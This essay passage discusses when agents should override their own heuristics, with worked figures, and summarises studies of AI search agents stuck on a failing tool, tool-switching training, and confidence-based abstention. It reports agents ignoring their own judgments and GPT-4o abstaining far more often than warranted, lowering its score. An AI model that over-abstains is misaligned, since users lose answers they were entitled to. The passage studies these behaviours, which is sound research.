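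Agolli replies that this is a good reason to heed every warning only if an agent can't even roughly tell accurate warnings from misleading ones. Suppose a climber's hand tends to hesitate over a badly tied knot, though she would say the knot looked fine. Her hesitation is then sensitive to a mistake that her considered judgement misses, and it can be useful without being a perfect guide.

Agolli thinks something like this could happen in an artificial agent. In his main example, an agent examines a software library and correctly concludes, by sound reasoning, that attackers could exploit one of the library's functions. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, though it hasn't found any particular error. The agent's self-assessment, which judges whether its conclusions are justified, accepts the warning. But whether the agent keeps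 its conclusion depends on an internal signal of how sound its reasoning was, and the self-assessment has no access to that signal. The agent therefore goes on believing a conclusion that it judges unjustified.

### A thousand warnings

To see whether this agent would do better to obey its self-assessment, Agolli considers 1,000 conclusions that have received such warnings. The warning is accurate in 900 cases, where the reasoning was unsound, and misleading in the other 100, where the reasoning was sound. The agent gains one unit for keeping a conclusion that came from sound reasoning, loses one for keeping a conclusion that didn't, and scores zero for giving a conclusion up.

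If the agent can't distinguish these cases, it should give up all 1,000 conclusions and score 0, because keeping them all would score 100 − 900 = −800. So Lasonen Aarnio's advice is right for an agent without a useful signal.

Now suppose the signal is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the unsound ones. If the agent keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it keeps 95 sound and 45 unsound ones, and scores 50. About 68% of the conclusions it keeps are sound, compared with 10% of all those that received warnings.

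The signal has to be very good to achieve this. If s is the share of sound conclusions among those with warnings, following the signal is better than giving up everything when

(rate of the signal in sound cases) / (rate in unsound cases) > (1 − s) × loss / (s × gain).

Here s is 0.1 and the gain and loss are equal, so the signal must be more than 9 times as common in sound cases as in unsound ones. It is 19 times as common. A signal present in 60% of sound cases and 10% of unsound ones would be only 6 times as common. Following it would score 60 − 90 = −30, so the agent should give up all its conclusions instead.

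Agolli then gives the self-assessment information of its own, such as the result of a rough test of the disputed step. The self-assessment approves a conclusion if the step passes the test and rejects it otherwise.

| Signal | Rough test | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Passed | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Not passed | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Passed | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Not passed | 3 | 836 |

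The agent's self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, approving 40 sound ones and rejecting 880 unsound ones. Even so, the score would fall by 13 if the self-assessment had a veto, meaning that the agent had to abandon every conclusion it rejected. The veto would affect only the 101 conclusions in the second row, which the agent would otherwise keep, and would discard 57 sound conclusions along with 44 unsound ones.

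| Policy | Sound kept | Unsound kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Follow the self-assessment alone | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Follow the signal | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| Follow the signal, subject to the veto | 38 | 1 | 37 |

A judge that is right 92% of the time can therefore be wrong in most of the cases where its veto matters. This can happen because the signal is even more reliable and correctly sorts 950 of the 1,000. If the 101 disputed conclusions had included 40 sound ones and 61 unsound ones, the veto would have raised the score by 21. The example therefore doesn't show that a veto usually does harm, only that it can.

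### Checking what is in dispute

The self-assessment makes a poor veto, but it is still informative. Of the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 that fail its self-assessment are unsound, compared with 1 of the 39 that pass. Suppose the agent now has to report its conclusions to others. It gains one unit for each sound conclusion it reports and loses one for each unsound one. It can also give up 0.2 units to check whether the reasoning behind a conclusion was sound, and withhold the conclusion if it wasn't.

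| What the agent does with the 140 conclusions it keeps | Score for reports |
|---|---|
| Report all of them unchecked | 50 |
| Withhold the 101 disputed ones and report the rest | 37 |
| Check all of them | 67 |
| Check the 101 disputed ones and report the rest unchecked | 73.8 |

Checking only the disputed conclusions is best because they contain most of the errors. The agent reports 57 sound conclusions from this group and loses 20.2 units to the checks, which leaves 36.8. It gets another 37 from the 39 undisputed conclusions. Checking those as well would subtract 7.8 units and prevent only one false report. If the agent checked all 1,000 conclusions that received warnings, it would find every sound one but finish with a score of −100.

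The advantage depends on how many units a check uses. Checking the conclusions that the agent's self-assessment rejects is better than reporting them unchecked as long as each check uses less than 44/101, or about 0.44 units. Checking the others is worthwhile only if a check uses less than 1/39, or about 0.03 units. Between these two values, the agent should check every rejected conclusion and no others.

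If the agent could use the signal when assessing itself, it would find that 56% of the disputed conclusions were sound and approve of keeping them, so it would no longer need to be in conflict with itself. It could reach the same result without the signal if it knew how often the conclusions it keeps after warnings turn out to be sound. Reflection did badly in the example because it lacked information that the faster process had, so Pollock can still say that a well-informed agent should follow its reasoning.

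Whether the agent is justified before it gets this information depends on whether the signal is part of its evidence. Agolli says there is reason to count some signals as evidence, even if the agent's self-assessment can't use them. An internalist could then say the agent is justified in keeping its conclusion, as long as the signal supports that conclusion strongly enough. If the signal isn't part of its evidence, keeping the conclusion is still a successful policy, but perhaps only an externalist would call it justified. The same question arose about the traveller with an unopened letter in her bag.

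### Comparative Authority

An agent's disagreement with its own self-assessment doesn't show which of the two is wrong. Agolli describes an auditing agent that concludes a firm has paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries have the same identifier. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, and the agent has no other evidence of a double payment. Its self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it. The agent that examined the software library has the same kind of conflict, but the auditing agent should give up its conclusion.

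Agolli compares two groups of 1,000 conclusions, each with 100 sound ones. In both groups, the agent keeps 140 conclusions and its self-assessment rejects all 1,000. In the first group, 95 of the 140 are sound, so giving the self-assessment a veto lowers the score from 50 to 0. In the second, only 45 are sound, so a veto raises the score from −50 to 0. Someone who knew only how often the agent and its self-assessment disagreed couldn't tell these groups apart. For the same reason, rewarding an agent for agreeing with its self-assessment might improve its conclusions or might just make the self-assessment repeat them.

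His alternative is a principle he calls Comparative Authority. When an agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, it has good reason to examine the conclusion but doesn't automatically have to give it up. The self-assessment should be able to force the agent to withdraw the conclusion only if there is evidence that this power makes the agent better at telling sound from unsound reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. Reliable information that already guides the agent should also be able to correct the self-assessment, but the self-assessment shouldn't merely repeat that information.

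Agolli admits that nobody has shown that any current system meets the conditions of his example. Studies suggest that language models contain information about their own errors that they can't fully report. But those studies concern whether answers are correct, and bad reasoning can produce a correct answer. They also don't show that, after a credible warning, the right kind of signal guides a model even though the model can't use that signal to assess itself.

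This affects who should bear the burden of proof. Comparative Authority requires evidence before the self-assessment gets a veto, but an agent without a good signal loses heavily if it ignores warnings that are usually right. In the example, an agent loses 800 units by keeping every conclusion instead of giving them all up, but only 13 from a mistaken veto. When nobody has tested an agent's signal, it seems safer to heed the warnings until someone does.

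### From conclusions to actions

Agolli's argument is about keeping or abandoning conclusions, while a heuristic often guides action. Pollock thinks reasoning should have the same authority over actions as over conclusions. In Pollock's *The Theoretical Basis*, agents use modules to evaluate plans and choose goals as well as to form beliefs. For example, wanting something gives an agent a reason to pursue it, but the belief that getting it would be disappointing should override the desire. Pollock remarks that people sometimes find it difficult to override a desire in this way. Knowing that a rule has failed may therefore not be enough to make someone stop following it.

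OSCAR treats the decision to adopt a plan as a belief that it should adopt the plan, so it can withdraw plans the same way it withdraws beliefs. Pollock notes that this is a belief in name only, because no objective fact makes it true. Whether an agent should adopt a plan also depends on what other plans it has found.

Agolli's figures therefore apply differently to action. Giving up a conclusion scores zero, but an agent that gives up a rule usually has to do something else. In his example, sound reasoning always leads to the right answer and unsound reasoning to the wrong one, so an agent that acted on its own conclusions would be right in 57 of the 101 disputed cases. It should do so if its only alternative were to toss a coin. If it had another method that was right in 60% of these cases, switching would get about 61 right, and the veto would be an improvement.

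Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose the agent loses nothing by not acting. Acting on all 101 disputed conclusions is then worthwhile only if the loss from a wrong action is less than 57/44 (about 1.3) times the gain from a right one. Agolli therefore gives the self-assessment more authority over risky actions than over beliefs. An agent may reasonably keep believing that some software is vulnerable but wait for a check before shutting down a hospital's computers.

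The traveller might have a useful signal too, such as feeling especially sure about some pairs. After a warning that is 90% likely to be true, she can expect recognition to be right 48.5% of the time, compared with 60% for geography. If geography does equally well whether or not she feels sure, she should follow recognition on the pairs she feels sure about only if she feels sure at least 1.6 times as often when recognition is right as when it is wrong. She can't learn whether this is true from the feeling itself, and the studies of confidence that Bishop and Trout describe give her reason to doubt the feeling. To find out, she would have to write down how sure she was about each pair before looking up the answers.

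## Whether current AI agents act on their judgment that a method has failed

Agolli's examples concern imaginary agents whose conduct conflicts with their own assessments. Researchers can look for such conflicts in real AI agents by copying an agent's conversation mid-task and questioning the copy, which leaves the original undisturbed. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* with seven agents, each a language model that answers questions using a search tool. Searching again after an unhelpful result is a rule of thumb that usually works for such agents. The researchers made the tool fail and checked whether the agents would stop searching.

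### A search tool that stops working

Each question required facts from two paragraphs in a collection of ten. An agent could search the collection, look up a keyword in the current article or give its final answer. It could take up to eight actions, and an unanswered question counted as wrong, but the basic instructions mentioned neither rule. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's collection. The agent still received text, as it would from a search engine with an outdated index, but the text was almost always useless.

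In some runs the tool failed throughout. In others it recovered after one, two or three bad results, began to fail at the third result, or never failed. An agent that gave up after one bad result would miss the good results from a tool that later recovered, and one that never gave up would use all its actions on a broken tool.

The researchers took three separate measurements:

- For the agent's judgment, they asked a copy whether the latest result was useful or useless.
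- For its beliefs, they asked another copy how likely it was to succeed if it kept searching, and how likely if it answered at once.
- For its action, they recorded what the original agent did next.

Every agent whose judgments the researchers recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most of them usually recognised useful results too. When a paragraph with a needed fact first appeared, four agents called it useful 77% to 98% of the time, and a fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, did so 57% of the time. The exception was Search-R1, which its developers had trained to search. It called 89% of the working tool's results useless.

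Even so, after five judgments of "useless" in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions and otherwise kept searching until they ran out of actions. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions. It answered only one of them when left alone, but got 114 right when the researchers forced it to answer at that point. On one question about someone called Barlow, it called every result irrelevant and recalled at the sixth step that Barlow was in a band, but kept searching until the end.

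### Why the agents kept searching

An agent could call five results useless without judging that the tool has failed, because it might see them as bad cases in a good environment and still expect the next search to work. This explanation may fit Qwen3-8B, whose estimates of its chances if it continued were too high. It fits Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B less well, because they rarely answered at once even when their own estimates favoured it. Llama-3.1-8B did so at only 32 of 595 such decisions, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443.

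Continuing was also a mistake in most of these cases. After five useless results, the three smallest models were right 15% to 17% of the time when they answered and at most 7% of the time when they carried on. In Agolli's main example, an agent does well to ignore its self-assessment because it has a better signal to follow. These agents don't seem to have had one, since they would have done better by stopping.

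There is evidence against another possible explanation, that the original agent never had the judgment its copy reported. The agents often wrote down their view of a result before acting. For the four general-purpose open models (models that anyone can download), this view agreed with the copy's at 87% to 96% of the decisions the researchers checked. After five written judgments of "useless" in a row, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each answered on only one of more than 260 questions.

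### Stopping on evidence or by the clock

An agent's success rate doesn't show what makes it stop. If the tool fails from the start, an agent that always answers on its sixth action behaves exactly like one that answers after five useless results. Zhang and colleagues distinguish them by comparing different histories at the same step:

Δ = P(answer, if every result so far seemed useless) − P(answer, if the latest result seemed useless but an earlier one seemed useful)

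Suppose an agent has seen five results. In one history, it judged all five useless. In the other, it judged the second useful and the last three useless. An agent that stops after five useless results in a row answers only in the first history, so its Δ is positive. An agent that decides when to stop only by how long it has been searching treats both histories the same, so its Δ is zero. An agent that tends to answer because it found something useful earlier has a negative Δ.

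The comparison has to be between answer rates at the same step. The researchers had first planned to compare how often an agent answers after four or five failures with how often it does so after one or two, regardless of step. On that measure, a simulated agent that always answered on its sixth action scored +0.50, even though it ignored the evidence completely.

The table gives Δ for the four general-purpose open models. The number in each name is roughly the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

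| Model | No help | Told the number of actions | Told a stopping rule | Stopping rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.31 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.33 |

A negative Δ isn't always a fault, because an agent that has already found something useful may be right to answer. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of useless results separately from that of earlier useful ones. Without help, each further useless result lowered the three smaller models' probability of answering by one or two percentage points, whereas an agent that was learning from its failures would have become more likely to answer.

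The same pattern appeared on 300 new questions, on a fact-checking task, and when the failing tool returned paragraphs on the right topic, which are harder to recognise as useless. In that last test, the models judged 84% to 97% of the bad results useless, and gave an answer on 2% to 23% of questions after five such judgments.

### What instructions changed

The agents may have interpreted their task as requiring evidence for any answer. Telling them that they could answer from their own knowledge made little difference to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. With that permission, Qwen3-8B answered sooner, whether or not the tool was going to recover. When the tool would have started working again after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions.

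When the tool never recovered, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B answered much more often if they were told how many actions they had and that an unanswered question counted as wrong. Qwen2.5-7B, which already answered about half of those questions, answered only slightly more often. But 51% to 79% of these three models' answers came on the last action. When the researchers doubled the limit to sixteen actions, the typical answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The agents made about twice as many searches but got no more answers right.

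An agent can reasonably wait for a known deadline if searches carry no penalty, since it can always answer at the end. Waiting becomes wasteful when each search loses points. In a test that deducted 0.05 points per search and awarded one point for a correct answer, the three smaller models still waited for the deadline, and only Qwen3-32B began to act partly on its own judgments. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored very well, but it did so by answering nearly every question regardless of the evidence.

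The most direct instruction, the stopping rule, told agents to answer from their own knowledge after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 partly followed it, while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early regardless of their judgments. Losing count does not fully explain the smaller models' behavior, because Δ was still between −0.14 and −0.24 when the researchers displayed a running count of useless results and asked the agents to weigh continuing against answering.

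Reasoning mode, in which a model writes out a longer chain of thought before acting, didn't solve the problem either. With this mode on, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of the questions where the tool never recovered, up from 11% without it, and its overall success improved. But it also answered before seeing any real result on 47% of the questions where the tool recovered after two failures. Its Δ was about zero, so the extra reasoning made the model answer sooner but didn't make it more responsive to the tool's failure.

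### Enforcing the rule

The researchers then took the decision away from the agents. The software running each agent tracked the agent's judgments and, after it had judged five results in a row useless, allowed it only to give a final answer. This rule guaranteed a positive Δ, so the relevant measure is whether the agents got more questions right. Averaged over all the ways the tool could behave, success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models in the table and Claude Haiku 4.5. When the tool never recovered, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 0% to 38%.

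The judgments contributed to this gain, since the rule did 1.1 to 2.9 points better than a version that labeled results "useless" at random at the same overall rate. But a crude program that called a result useless when it shared few words with the question did about as well as the agents' judgments. At least for failures this obvious, an agent's self-assessment can be simple, but something has to turn it into a decision.

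Five is not always the right number. The researchers chose it by trying the rule on 100 practice questions, in conditions where a tool that was going to recover did so after at most three failures. When they let the tool recover after five failures instead, the rule made Qwen3-8B give up just too soon, and its success fell from 41.0% to 19.7%. When the tool never recovered, the rule raised its success from 0.7% to 15.3%. If these were the only two possibilities, the switching threshold would be

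21.3 / (21.3 + 14.6) ≈ 0.59,

so the rule would help only if more than 59% of such tools were permanently broken. Like the agent with the locked chest, an agent with a failing search tool can't tell how many failures are enough unless it has some idea of how often such tools recover.

### A partial exception and a second tool

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help. The researchers hadn't saved most of its judgments, so they compared tools that had failed from the start with tools that had failed only from the third result. At the same step, Claude Sonnet 5 was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when the tool had failed from the start. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 2 points less likely to answer in that case, and Search-R1 was 3 points less likely.

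Even Claude Sonnet 5 often carried on too long. Without the enforced rule, it ran out of actions on 29 of the 65 questions on which the rule took effect. Enforcing the rule raised its success rate with a permanently broken tool from 40% to 51%, although its average gain across all conditions was too small to be statistically reliable on 100 questions. Zhang and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-sol only to label data and tested no agent built on a model from OpenAI or Google, so their results don't show how those models would behave with a failing tool.

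In the main experiment, an agent that stopped searching had to rely on its memory. This might have made it reluctant to stop, so the researchers added a backup tool that searched an undamaged copy of the collection. They described it to the agents as slower and more expensive, and suggested using it when the main tool didn't help. When the main tool was permanently broken, Qwen3-32B had switched to the backup by the fourth action on 95% of questions and Qwen3-8B on 73%, usually after the first useless result. Qwen2.5-7B had switched on 49% and Llama-3.1-8B on 17%. Llama-3.1-8B got 5% of these questions right, compared with 50% when its main tool worked.

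No unaided agent became noticeably more likely to leave the main tool as useless results accumulated. This is a weak criticism of the two Qwen3 models, because switching after one bad result is sensible when a good alternative is available, and Δ misses switches that early since it only covers decisions after at least three results. It is a stronger criticism of Llama-3.1-8B, which kept using a broken tool when a working one was available. When the researchers disabled the main tool after five useless results, Llama's success rate rose from 5% to 22%.

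### Training an agent to switch

Agents might learn when to give up a method if training rewarded them for doing so. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested this with the puzzle of the key, the hammer and the locked chest. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million games played by a program that switched to the hammer with exactly the probability that the chest had changed. The models imitated the program closely. When 5% of chests had changed, the models assigned the hammer a probability of 22% after the key failed once and 56% after it failed twice. The correct probabilities were 21% and 57%.

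The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The trained models chose the better tool more often, even when that meant giving up the key, which usually works. After one failure, when the key is still the better bet, the hammer's share of choices fell from 22% to 10%. After two, when the hammer is better, it rose from 56% to 77%. For a chest with a 30% chance of having changed, one failure is enough to justify switching, and the hammer's share after one failure rose from 67% to 84%.

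This worked only if the models already tried the hammer often enough. In versions of the training games where the program switched in time in at most one of every 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 training runs learned to switch. Reinforcement learning even reduced the small probability the models had given the hammer by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

The method works on groups of attempts at the same problem and compares each attempt with the group's average. If every attempt in a group fails, there is nothing to learn from. A group can teach the model to switch only if at least one attempt uses the hammer and wins. If each attempt at a changed chest has a probability q of doing this, a group of N attempts contains at least one such success with probability

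1 − (1 − q)^N.

Adding these probabilities over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups, which the researchers could calculate before reinforcement learning began. A run's chance of learning to switch was 10% with about 10 expected successful groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80.

The number of successful groups matters more than the number of successful attempts. Suppose q is 1%, an invented figure, and a run makes 102,400 attempts with 5% of chests changed. With groups of 4, the run covers 25,600 chests, 1,280 of them changed, and should produce about 50 successful groups. With groups of 256, it covers 400 chests, 20 of them changed, and should produce about 18. Both runs should produce about 51 winning uses of the hammer, but in the second they are concentrated in fewer groups. In the experiment, 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4 learned to switch,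 compared with 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

After the usual tool failed, the model usually learned to switch tools either for all nine rules tested or for none. Each rule paired an obstacle with its usual tool. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch for none of the rules, in 53 for all nine, and in 19 for some. In the successful runs, it seems to have learned something general, such as "after the usual tool fails, try the other one". In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

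A failure to learn may also result from too little training. With four or eight times as much, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in one of every 232 decisions. Extra training worked better when a run continued than when it restarted from the original model, because restarting discarded its progress. With the same total training, 9 of 10 runs succeeded without restarts, but only 3 of 10 succeeded at least once when the researchers split the training into eight fresh starts.

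These models had at most 85 million parameters and worked only on puzzles in a simple artificial language. The figure of 35 depends on this setting and on the training method. With a lower learning rate, for example, the models needed two to three times as many successful groups. OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pretrained model, switched after one failure 95% of the time when it had only a weak expectation about which tool would work, and 74% of the time when it had a strong one. But it couldn't play whole games reliably enough to be trained further.

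The puzzle results suggest one reason why training Search-R1 to search didn't teach it to stop when the evidence showed that searching wasn't working. If a model almost never stops to answer after a run of useless results, rewards for correct answers have few chances to reinforce doing so. Nobody has tested this explanation on Search-R1, and another possible reason is that its training included few broken tools.

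### Changing a correct answer

Agents can also be too ready to abandon a method or an answer that works. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. The models struggled, and sometimes their results got worse. Reviewing its answers can lower a model's accuracy even when it finds many of its errors. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, then changes 10% of the right answers to wrong ones and fixes 30% of the wrong ones. It loses 8 right answers and gains 6.

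Later work is more encouraging about some kinds of correction. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning as the models were writing it. Open models often corrected these errors, including models without special training in long reasoning. This is compatible with the earlier result, because noticing a planted error while working is a different task from deciding whether a finished answer is wrong.

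Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how advice affects a model's choices in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then showed each model the answer and supposed accuracy of a second model, which they had invented, and let it choose again. They measured confidence by the probabilities the first model gave to each option, adjusted to match how often it was right.

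Bayes' theorem gives the ideal response. If the model is 90% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79,

and it should keep its answer. It should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Google's Gemma 3 12B switched far more readily than this when the researchers hid its first answer from it:

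| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Switched more than half the time if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the most striking because an adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information. On average, contrary advice moved the model's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' theorem, while supporting advice moved it about 1.1 times as far.

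When the model could see its first answer, it changed that answer in response to contrary advice 39% of the time, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. In an easier task, the researchers displayed a wrong answer as if the model had given it, and the model changed that answer about three quarters of the time, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw.

Seeing its own answer made the model overconfident, and contrary advice made it underconfident, so the two errors partly cancelled out. After contrary advice, its confidence was 30 points too low on average when its answer was hidden, but only 9 points too high when its answer was visible. A model can therefore look fairly reasonable under criticism because its errors offset each other, and changing what it can see may remove that offset. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep answers they could see. These models date from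 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond to advice differently.

### Withholding an answer

Language models can use their confidence to decide whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without the option to abstain and then with it. Its confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second much better than the question's difficulty did. It was about equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%.

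To test whether confidence caused this behaviour, the researchers took a pattern of internal activity typical of high-confidence answers and added it, or its reverse, to Gemma 3 27B while the model was processing a question. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is good evidence that the pattern influences abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence alone. The researchers found the pattern by comparing cases in which the model favoured its best answer over abstaining by a large margin with cases in which the margin was small, so it may partly encode a preference for answering.

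These results are consistent with those from the failing search tool. Abstaining requires a model to act on its confidence about one question at one moment. To abandon a failing tool, an agent has to combine several judgments over time and act on the result, which most of the agents failed to do.

Models that act on their confidence can also do so badly. Without the option to abstain, GPT-4o got 637 questions right and 363 wrong. With it, GPT-4o got 300 right and 134 wrong and abstained on the other 566. If a right answer gains one point, a wrong one loses one and abstaining scores zero, the option lowered its score from 274 to 166. Abstaining this often is worthwhile only if a wrong answer loses at least about one and a half times as many points as a right one gains. GPT-4o abstained this often partly because the instructions said that some questions might have no correct answer, although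 all of them had one.

The effect of instructions also varied by model. When the researchers told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, wording that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B until the threshold was very high. They then tested 20 paraphrases on Gemma. With 13 of them, it abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers used the most effective one. They excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the findings describe models that were already willing to abstain.

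It is also unclear whether models act on the confidence they express in words. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence helped predict whether a model abstained in all four models they analysed, even after they accounted for the confidence implied by the models' answer probabilities. Agolli cites another 2026 study, by Wang and colleagues, which found that stated confidence did not guide whether models abstained, even when the penalties for error made abstaining the best choice.
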